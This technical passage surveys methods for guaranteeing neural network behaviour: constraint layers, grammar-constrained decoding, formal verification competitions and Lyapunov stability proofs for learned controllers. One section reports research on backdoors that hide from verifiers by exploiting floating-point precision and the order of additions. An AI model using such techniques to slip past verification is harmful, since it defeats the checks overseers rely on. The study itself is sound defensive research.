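A designer can also add a final layer that replaces any forbidden output with an allowed one. The simplest case is a single linear rule, a·y ≤ b, where y is the list of output numbers. The allowed outputs form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the nearest allowed point to y is

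P(y) = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / |a|²

An output that already obeys the rule stays the same, because the maximum is then zero.

Suppose the purchasing program has 100 left to spend and a network proposes payments of 70 and 50. The rule is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 100, so a = (1, 1) and b = 100. The proposal is 20 over the limit and |a|² is 2, so the formula takes 10 off each payment and leaves 60 and 40. The cap holds whatever the network's weights are, but the program pays neither bill in full. Paying the first bill and postponing the second might have been more useful, even though that output is further from the proposal.

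Enforcing several rules is harder, because correcting for one can break another. The same formula would turn payments of 5 and 115 into −5 and 105, which corrects the total but makes one payment negative. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives a formula that enforces several linear rules in one step by moving the output parallel to the boundaries of the rules it already satisfies. The rules can change with the input. Min and Azizan also prove that the restricted network can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the rules. But the rules must be independent of one another, and there can't be more of them than there are outputs (an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity count as one). The formula therefore doesn't cover two payments that can't be negative and whose total is capped, because that takes three rules for two outputs.

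Min and Azizan measured the trade-offs of the guarantee on a simulated vehicle that had to steer around two obstacles. They compared their layer with an unconstrained network, a network penalised for violations during training, and a conventional controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step.

| Controller | Cost of the route | Largest violation | Computing time on the test set (ms) |
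|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 422 | 158 | 0.23 |
| Network trained with penalties | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.71 |
| Conventional safe controller | 948 | 0 | 579 |

HardNet's routes had a cost-function value 8 per cent higher than those of the network trained with penalties, and took about 12 times as long to compute. HardNet was still about 200 times faster than the conventional controller. The guarantee covers the network's commands, but whether they keep the vehicle clear of the obstacles depends on the equations of motion being right.

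The constraint can improve accuracy. In another test, the network had to learn a curve from 50 points that covered only part of its range, and limits on the curve's values cut the mean squared error from 1.85 to 0.16. The limits supplied information about regions without data. But training can become much slower. On an optimisation problem with 100 variables, it took 1,344 seconds, compared with 78 for the unconstrained network.

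### When the layer only approximates the rule

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) removes the limit on the number of rules, provided that the allowed set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed points never leaves it. Its layer alternates between two simpler sets until the output settles close to the nearest allowed point. The proposal of 5 and 115 would end up near 0 and 100. Because the layer stops after a fixed number of rounds, its output satisfies the equations among the rules but may slightly break the inequalities. Grontas and colleagues accepted violations of up to 0.001 in their tests, and the layer stayed well below that.

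The area around an obstacle isn't convex, because a straight line between two safe points can pass through the obstacle. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles non-convex limits by treating each curved boundary as flat near the current output, taking a cautious step towards the allowed set, and repeating this 500 times. The paper proves that the violation shrinks towards zero as the steps continue, if the limits are smooth enough and meet some further conditions.

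In tests on a simulated vehicle with one obstacle, using 100 starting positions, the layer's solutions were on average 1.4 per cent worse than those of a conventional solver, and the worst was 18 per cent worse. Small violations remained, of up to 0.006 for the obstacle rule, where the limit was 1, and up to 0.058 for the equations of motion. A designer could allow for such errors by making the obstacle slightly larger in the program than in reality. But a later trial could produce a larger error than any of these 100 did, so these layers don't make a forbidden output impossible.

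### Masking tokens against a grammar

A language model's output is text, so a rule about it has to take a different form. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one using those probabilities.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how to keep this process within a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. A parser takes the text so far and returns the tokens that could come next in a valid text. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero, scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draws a token. It then repeats these steps with the longer text.

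Suppose the purchasing program needs a payment order in JSON, a common format for exchanging data. After `"amount":` the model gives a probability of 0.6 to `about`, 0.3 to `40` and 0.1 to `45`. The grammar requires a number, so the mask removes `about`, and the probabilities of `40` and `45` rise to 0.75 and 0.25. If the program draws `40`, the next token can be another digit, a decimal point, a comma or a closing bracket, but not `pounds`.

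With a correct parser, no finished order can break the grammar, however bad the model is. This is only a safety property, because the mask doesn't ensure that the model ever finishes the order. JSON sets no limit on the length of a number, so a model could keep adding digits until it ran out of tokens. The method can also reach a dead end if the parser lets through a beginning that has no valid continuation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ordinary masking relies on this never happening, and that otherwise the program has to backtrack.

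A valid payment order can still name the wrong payee. The designer can restrict the payee field to a list of approved suppliers, but the model may choose the wrong one. Computer Architecture Today gives the example of forcing quotations to match a passage in a document exactly. This prevents invented quotations, but an exact quotation can still be misleading, and no grammar can determine whether a summary is faithful to its source.

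### From grammar to types

The grammars these parsers use can ensure that a program's brackets match, but not that it declares variables before using them or never multiplies two pieces of text. Compilers check many such rules through types, which record whether a value is a number, text or something else.

To mask by type, the checker has to work out whether an unfinished program could still become correct. Suppose a function must return a whole number, and the model has written `return name`, where `name` holds text. The expression has the wrong type, but `return name.length` would be correct. The checker therefore has to block the semicolon that would end the statement and allow the full stop that would continue it. A checker that looks too few steps ahead will block some correct programs, while one that is too permissive will let the model start code that it can't complete correctly.

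*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes a more general framework, ChopChop, which makes a model's output follow rules about the meaning of code as well as its form. Code that follows the rules can still be wrong. For example, rules about types would not stop a function from returning the length of an address instead of the length of a name, because both have the same type.

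### How masking distorts the model's choices

The mask removes tokens that can't lead to a valid text, but it doesn't account for how likely the remaining tokens are to lead to one. Suppose a model starts with the token *a* with probability 0.9 or *b* with probability 0.1. It then produces a valid ending only 1 per cent of the time after *a*, but always after *b*. Because both tokens can lead to a valid text, the mask keeps both, and the program draws *a* 90 per cent of the time. After *a*, the mask forces a valid ending that the model would almost never have produced without it.

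Without a mask, the model would produce the legal string starting with *a* with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the one starting with *b* with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. About 8 per cent of its legal strings (0.009/0.109) would therefore start with *a*, compared with 90 per cent under masking.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows the same effect with strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. If the model gives all strings equal probability, each of the 17 valid ones should appear one time in 17, but with masking, 00000 appears half the time.

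A program could get the proportions right by letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid string. In the example with *a* and *b*, this takes about nine attempts per valid string, but for a long program in a strict language it might take millions. Alternatively, the program could multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model will then complete a valid string. In the example, this gives the correct weights of 0.009 and 0.1 at the first step. For real grammars, the calculation would have to cover every valid continuation, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical.

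Researchers have therefore looked for approximations. *AdapTrack* (2025) aims to preserve the ratios between the model's probabilities, so that if one valid string is twice as likely as another without the constraint, it remains twice as likely with it. Grammar-aligned decoding, which *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* attributes to Park and colleagues, reaches the right proportions only in the limit. *The Parser Already Knows* proposes a lightweight correction for the bias.

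*GrammarRL* changes the model instead. It generates text with the mask in place, scores each complete output, and trains the model towards outputs that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The model can thus learn to avoid openings that lead to low-scoring outputs. Because the mask stays on, the answers will be grammatical even if poor training makes them worse.

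Restoring the model's own proportions doesn't make its preferences right. If the model favours the wrong payee, a perfect correction will reproduce that preference.

### Do format constraints make answers worse?

The evidence is mixed. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that constraints can significantly reduce accuracy when the model's tokens don't match the symbols of the grammar. For instance, a model may normally write a quotation mark and a closing bracket as one token, while the grammar treats them as two symbols. If the program forces the model to write them separately, it has to continue from a sequence of tokens it rarely saw in training. The paper proposes an algorithm called DOMINO, which enforces the grammar while interfering with the model's usual tokens as little as possible. It adds little or no computing time and often makes generation faster than without constraints.

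*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* found that constraints can help models write code, but how much depends on how well the constraints match the programs the task calls for. When the match was good, the small model Gemma-2-2B gained more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B. Both models date from 2024, so the gain may be smaller still for the best current models, which make fewer errors of form.

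These findings are compatible if the harm comes mainly from how a constraint is implemented and how well it suits the task. Scoring may also matter. A test that counts every unreadable answer as wrong favours constraints, but much of that advantage disappears if a person picks the answer out of free text. A grammar that permits only a final number prevents the model from writing out its working first, which could hurt it on arithmetic. Adding a free-text field before the answer avoids that problem, and the mask still guarantees the form of the number.

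## Proving limits on a trained neural network

Most trained networks have no built-in limit on their outputs, but an engineer may still be able to prove one after training. Given a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the engineer has to show that f(x) is in Y for every x in X. In contract terms, X is the precondition and Y is the postcondition.

For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one step in each colour value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Y might contain every output that gives the correct class the top score. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, and each can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, so X contains up to 3^3,072 images, far too many to test individually.

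A verifier is a program that tries to settle such a question. It proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y), or stops without an answer, usually because it has run out of time.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

An early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers built an early prototype from 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and picks one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks. For example, the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very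 small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

Reluplex searches for a violation of the desired property. It combines the network's equations, the limits on the input and the opposite of the property, then looks for numbers that satisfy all of them. If there are none, the property holds. Without the ReLU units, everything would be linear, and the standard simplex algorithm could do the search. Reluplex extends that algorithm by giving each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It allows pairs of values that don't match the ReLU function at first, then repairs the mismatches one by one. If that isn't enough, it splits the problem into two cases, one where a unit is on and passes its input through, and one where it is off and outputs zero.

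Splitting on all 300 units would produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. In the experiments, Reluplex could ignore many of the units, which made the search far smaller.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Finding one is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when all three are 0, and otherwise equals 0. One unit can therefore test whether at least one of the three is true, and a network can combine thousands of such tests. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

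This result concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. The question is still answerable, unlike some questions about arbitrary programs, because a ReLU network has a finite number of on-off patterns. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

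### Intervals, straight lines and case splits

The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval bound propagation. The verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each unit's value can take. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and a small network computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each ReLU term is between 0 and 1, so the method gives y a range of 0 to 2. But y is the absolute value of x, so its true maximum is 1. The method overestimates because it treats the two terms as independent, as if x could be 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The bound is sound, but too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1. In a deep network, each layer can add to the overestimate from the layer before.

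Linear relaxation keeps track of how the terms depend on x. It bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. If a unit's input z is between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

which is the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The x cancels when the verifier adds these bounds, and the result is the exact limit, y ≤ 1. For a lower bound, the verifier can use any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1, and choose the slope that works best.

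The verifier can also get the exact answer from intervals by splitting the input range at x = 0. The second term is 0 when x is between 0 and 1, and the first term is 0 when x is between −1 and 0. The other term is at most 1 in each half, so y never exceeds 1.

Some networks need both techniques. Take y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) over the same range. The output is 0 until x reaches 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Intervals give an upper limit of 1, and the best choice of straight lines gives 0.75, so neither can prove that y stays below 0.6. If the range is split at x = 0, the lines give a limit of 0 on the left half and 0.5 on the right, which proves that y stays below 0.6.

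Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier calculates a bound for the whole problem and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input range or by fixing one unit as on or off, and tries again on each part. It discards every part it can prove and usually searches for counterexamples too. Once every unit is fixed, the network is linear and the bounds can be exact, so the method is complete for ReLU networks if it has unlimited time and exact arithmetic. Bound propagation runs well on graphics processors, which can handle many parts at once. The best tools in the 2026 competition combined it with branch and bound.

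### Results of the 2026 competition

The competition tested 13 tools on a main track of 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It settled 3,164, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

That share overstates how well verification works in general. Nearly a third of the questions come from one benchmark with networks of only about 4,000 parameters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, settled 46 per cent of the questions. The tools' developers also vote on which benchmarks go into the main track. The selection changes from year to year, so comparing the shares across years doesn't measure progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen,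 Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 main benchmarks, compared with 24 in 2026.

The results of α,β-CROWN on individual benchmarks vary a lot:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Input numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
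| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (binary networks) | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let only one pixel vary. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of 200 questions about them within the limit of 100 seconds each. The benchmark's creators had deliberately made these questions hard by removing the ones that a simple method could settle. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, most of whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

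### How far this is from language models

The two vision transformers, with two and three layers, classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The proof for each of the 123 images shows that the predicted class stays the same when any or all colour values change by up to one step, as in a slight brightening of the whole image.

The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, over ten million times as many as these transformers. Attention layers are also harder to bound than ReLU layers. Besides multiplications, they use softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions, so changing one score affects every proportion. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) seeks tighter bounds for transformers by optimising exactly over the softmax step. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 questions in another competition benchmark, which includes transformers among networks of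 up to 68 million parameters, but those networks take only five numbers as input.

For full-sized language models, researchers have looked for weaker guarantees. *BEAVER* (2025) notes that sound verification is generally considered infeasible at that scale, and describes a verifier that handles one prompt at a time. The verifier explores the model's possible replies and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the purchasing program asks a model for an amount, which must not exceed 100. If the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 0.90 and the unacceptable ones 0.03, the unexplored replies account for the remaining 0.07. The probability of an acceptable reply must therefore be between 0.90 and 0.97, and further exploration narrows the range. This bound is sound but applies only to that prompt, whereas the image proofs cover every input in a set.

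*BlockCert* (2025) attempts a broader claim about TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The method replaces parts of the model with simpler extracted versions and uses a theorem to bound how far the result can differ from the original. A proof assistant checked the theorem, but its error figures are measured on a chosen set of prompts. The theorem also assumes Lipschitz bounds that nobody can yet prove for every block of a real transformer. The paper therefore claims no formal guarantee for all inputs.

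The operator of a language model mostly wants to know how likely the model is to do something harmful, so a probability would often be more useful than a robustness proof. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that verification research on transformers has concentrated on robustness to altered inputs. Engineers have long estimated the probability of rare failures in control systems by sampling the dangerous cases more often and then correcting for the oversampling, but adapting those techniques to language models remains an open problem.

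### Training a network to be easier to verify

Certified training makes the proof part of the training goal. For each training image, the program propagates a box of altered images through the network and calculates the worst score that the correct class could get. It then adjusts the weights to improve both that worst score and the score on the original image. The resulting weights give tight bounds, but the network loses some accuracy.

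Ladner and colleagues give results for convolutional networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the answer robust to such changes for 66.0 per cent. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Networks trained without any such goal commonly exceed 95 per cent on CIFAR-10, so training for even the weaker guarantee reduced accuracy by more than ten points.

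Time limits on verification can distort these figures. A wider version of the first network got 85.4 per cent of images right, but its certified share was only 60.3 per cent, compared with 66.0 per cent for the narrower network. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the wide network's images, even with 1,000 seconds for each, and on 6.6 per cent of the narrow network's. The true robust share is therefore between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent for the wide network and between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent for the narrow one. The wide network may well be more robust, but a designer who compares only the certified figures would reject it.

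### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior at all. The program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a probability of at least p under this noise, and p is above one half, no change to the input smaller than

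r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The guarantee holds because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the winner's share can't fall below one half until the shift reaches r.

The program can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates p from samples. Suppose it runs 1,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25, on a scale where each colour value goes from 0 to 1, and all of them get the same answer. Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. A larger radius would take more samples or more noise.

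This works for a network of any design, provided it is practical to run the network that many times for each answer. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the deployed system also has to answer by vote. More noise gives larger radii but hides detail the network needs, so accuracy falls here too.

### The input set as a stand-in

A proof covers exactly the inputs in X. Nobody can define the set that matters, as with the pedestrian detector's road scenes, so engineers substitute sets they can write down, usually small boxes around known examples.

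The substitute property may cover only very small changes. One benchmark for indoor robots tests whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. The camera will move further than that whenever the robot moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties.

For text, it isn't even clear which points belong in the box. The safeNLP benchmark covers classifiers for tasks such as detecting when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. safeNLP makes variants of each sentence by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing, and draws the smallest box that contains the numbers for all the variants. A proof then shows that every point in the box gets the right label. Many points in the box may correspond to no sentence,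 and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

Another approach puts a second network in front of the one under test. In one benchmark, a generator turns a distance and four noise values into a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. X can then be a range of distances, which means more to an engineer than a range of pixel values. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so someone still has to argue that real roads look like them. (How to choose the specification in the first place is a larger problem, which affects every method.)

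### Real numbers and rounded ones

Like Lipschitz certificates, most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic. With rounding, the result can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, so calculating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The order of additions inside a network depends on the software library, the processor and how many inputs the network handles at once.

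Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide backdoors from verifiers. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a few units that compute a sum like the one above. With one result, the network works normally and gets 98.11 per cent of test images right. With the other, the added units change the answers, and accuracy drops to 0.11 per cent.

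One of Szász and colleagues' networks failed in 32-bit arithmetic and worked in 64-bit, and another did the reverse. All eight verifiers they tested missed the backdoor when it was set to appear at a precision other than the one the verifier used. A third network, whose backdoor depended on the order of additions, worked in seven of eight test settings but failed when the Flux library ran it on a graphics processor one image at a time. Four of the verifiers missed this backdoor, including β-CROWN, a predecessor of the 2026 winner. The other four caught it, but the researchers attribute this to luck, since those tools happen to use wider ranges or a different order of addition.

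Tobler and colleagues had found flaws in a certifier's own calculations. Here the verifier's calculations can be correct and the proven limit can still fail, because the proof covers the real-number function and the deployed program computes a slightly different one. An attacker had to build these networks on purpose, and ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny. If the rounding error has a known bound, an engineer could prove a slightly stricter limit than necessary and leave the difference as a margin. This could work for a network from a trusted source, but a margin offers little protection if the source is unknown. Szász and colleagues expect that a practical solution will have to keep the precision and order of operations fixed in the deployed system, so that the verifier can follow the same steps.

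The competition's organisers face a milder version of this problem. They rerun every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, and some are so close to the limit that whether they count depends on rounding. In 2026, a counterexample that missed by no more than 0.0001 in the output earned its points but couldn't overturn another tool's claim of proof.

### Bugs in verifiers and proof certificates

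Verifiers are also part of the trusted code, and many contain mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. Agate received 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Counterexample errors are much less dangerous, because anyone can expose a bad counterexample by running the network. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

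False proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers reject a claim of proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while the overall winner proved 123. ACT received full marks, but the benchmark's creators had already removed images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining properties may not reveal unsound tools. ACT's score could therefore be the result of either a better method or a bug.

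Benchmarks with known answers help test verifiers. One encodes logic puzzles that have known solutions, and another hides counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. Passing such tests makes a verifier more credible but, as with any other software, doesn't prove it correct.

Proof certificates would remove the need to trust the verifier. The verifier records each step of its proof, and a much simpler program checks the steps. To certify that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1 for x between −1 and 1, the certificate would list the two cases from the split. If x ≥ 0, then y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole range and that the arithmetic is right.

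This would suit a tool such as Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, settling 3,108 questions with no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and describe it as "vibe-coded". With a certificate, a user could rely on its answers without trusting code that a language model wrote.

The drawback is that certificates can be very large, since a proof may need a separate argument for each of a huge number of cases, whereas a counterexample is a single input. Several research groups have built verifiers that produce certificates, and Ladner and colleagues list mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. For now, trust in the 1,982 proofs credited to α,β-CROWN depends on its code being correct and on the other tools' failure to find a counterexample.

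## Proving that a learned controller is stable

A proof about a network's output covers a single run, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects its next input. Suppose a verifier proves that a heating network never changes a room's temperature by more than 0.1 degrees in a minute. The room could still warm by 6 degrees an hour if the network kept heating at that limit. To show that the temperature settles, an engineer has to analyse the network and the room together.

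### Lyapunov functions

Aleksandr Lyapunov published the standard method in 1892. The engineer looks for a function V that gives every state of the system a number, rather like its energy, and shows that this number falls at every step. If the target state is 0, V is a Lyapunov function when

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x,
- V(next x) < V(x) for every state x other than 0.

The last condition concerns only one step, but it covers every state, so the engineer doesn't have to follow any trajectory. The argument about the spending cap worked the same way.

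Take a system with one state variable, where next x = 0.9x + u and a learned controller chooses u. If the engineer can prove that u is never larger than 0.05 times x in size, then

|next x| ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.05|x| = 0.95|x|

and V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function. Any error more than halves in 14 steps, whatever else the network does. If u may reach 0.2 times x, the factor is 1.1 and the calculation proves nothing. The network might choose u = −0.2x, which would shrink the error to 0.7x, or u = 0.2x, which would make it grow by a tenth at every step.

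The distance to the target often fails as a choice of V, because a stable system can move away from the target before it comes back. Suppose a vehicle has a sideways offset p and a heading error q, and each step changes them to 0.5p + 2q and 0.5q. From p = 0 and q = 1, the offset jumps to 2 before it shrinks toward zero. But V = |p| + 5|q| falls by at least a tenth at every step, because its next value is at most 0.5|p| + 4.5|q|. From the same starting point, V goes from 5 to 4.5 and then to 3.25.

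Finding the weight of 5 is easy for two linear equations. For nonlinear systems, theorems guarantee that a stable system has a Lyapunov function, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) notes that they mostly don't show how to construct one. Many researchers therefore train a second neural network to act as V.

### Regions of attraction

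Many systems return to their target only from some starting states. If next x = 0.5x + x³, a start at 0.5 leads to 0.375, then 0.24, and on towards 0, but a start at 1 leads to 1.5, then 4.1, and on without limit. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns, here those between about −0.707 and 0.707. For a complicated system, a proof usually covers only part of this region. Sasaki argues in *Lyapunov‒Barrier Duality* that Lyapunov thought of stability as a property of regions, and that this view faded from later textbooks.

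Verifiers usually check the conditions over a box of states, but a falling V throughout the box isn't enough, because the system can still leave the box. If the box for the vehicle holds all p and q between −1 and 1, the vehicle can start inside it at p = 0, q = 1 and move to p = 2, q = 0.5. V is lower at the new state, but that state is outside the box, where the engineer has proved nothing.

Older methods deal with this by keeping only the states where V is below its lowest value on the edge of the box. For the vehicle, that means V < 1, which covers a tenth of the box. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) allows a larger region that is cut off at the edge of the box, provided that no step from inside the region leaves the box. For the vehicle, this raises the limit on V to 2.25, and the region covers 35 per cent of the box.

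### The learn-and-check loop

Researchers usually train the controller and V together, starting from something that already works, because joint training from random weights often fails to converge. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first train the controller to copy a linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller calculated from a linear approximation of the system near its target. They then train V to suit this controller, and finally adjust both networks together, with a penalty wherever V does not decrease.

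Counterexample-guided training starts a search from random states and moves each one in small steps in the direction that makes V rise most. It adds the counterexamples it finds to the training data. After each round, a formal verifier checks the whole region, and training resumes if the check fails.

The guarantee comes entirely from the final check, so the steps before it can be approximate. Earlier methods looked for counterexamples during training with solvers that needed a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues used only a search that needed little, and ran the verifier after training.

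V can be designed so that the verifier only has to check that it falls. If g is any network, then |g(x) − g(0)| plus a small multiple of the distance to the target is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Training also needs to reward a large region. Otherwise, the networks can satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*.

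Mistakes in this procedure have produced false guarantees. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier program for a simulated vertical take-off aircraft had skipped parts of the box, and the training no longer worked once they corrected the error. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that two other methods didn't ensure the right command at the target. The system wouldn't stay at the target even if it started there, so the claimed proof of convergence was unsound.

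### What researchers have verified since 2024

MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024) presented the work of Yang and colleagues as a step towards safer robots and autonomous vehicles. The simulated systems were an upright pendulum, a vehicle following a path and a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane. In the hardest test, the drone had only six distance readings from a lidar (a laser range sensor), and another network had to estimate its state from them. The proof had to cover eight variables (four for the state and four for the errors in estimating it), and the verifier took 8.9 hours.

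Shi and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2026, reduced that to 0.8 hours. They trained the networks on the verifier's bounds instead of individual counterexamples. During training, their program splits the box wherever the bounds are too loose, and the verifier then starts from these pieces. The table compares the two sets of results. The last column, calculated from Shi and colleagues' figures, shows how much of the box they examined is covered by the newer region.

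| System | Variables | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, Shi and colleagues | Growth in region | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (large torque) | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times | 88% |
| Path-following vehicle (large torque) | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times | 58% |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 2.0 times | 52% |
| Quadrotor, full state known | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16 times | 1% |
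| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times | 0.1% |

The growth of 164 times corresponds to a region only about 1.9 times as wide in every direction, because volume in eight dimensions is the product of eight widths. The share of 0.1 per cent makes the region seem smaller than it is, since a box with 43 per cent of the original width in each direction would have the same share. The original box was small, though, and extended only about 10 centimetres above and below the drone's target height.

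Li and colleagues got much larger regions for systems that move continuously instead of in steps. They start with a small training box and enlarge it to include the farthest states that successful trajectories pass through. For a four-variable system, a cart balancing a pole, the region was over 300 times as large as the best earlier one, and the proof took 21 hours. For a six-variable quadrotor, they could prove only that the drone never leaves a certain region once inside, and the proof took 58 hours.

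Their twelve-variable quadrotor, which moves in all three dimensions, has no stability proof. They simulated over a million trajectories, and all of them reached the target. This is strong evidence that failures are rare among randomly chosen starts (fewer than about three in a million, with 95 per cent confidence), but it can't rule out a small region of starts that fail. A longer search often still found states where V rises. The controller may nevertheless be stable, because V may be the wrong function for proving it.

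Researchers disagree more about how to get past this barrier of dimension than about the method. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove that checking a V made of flat pieces is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, as with ReLU networks in general. They process the pieces in parallel to save time. An earlier paper on the method, also called *Hyperlyve* (2026), reports a proof for a simple cubic system with ten variables in 115 seconds, compared with 740 seconds for α,β-CROWN. The number of pieces doubled with each added variable, from 32 for five variables to 1,024 for ten.

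Other work on systems of this size relies on samples. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) tests a ten-variable example at many points and says that formally verifying such systems is still challenging for current tools. *SCORE* (2026) replaces proof with a statistical certificate based on extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare maxima.

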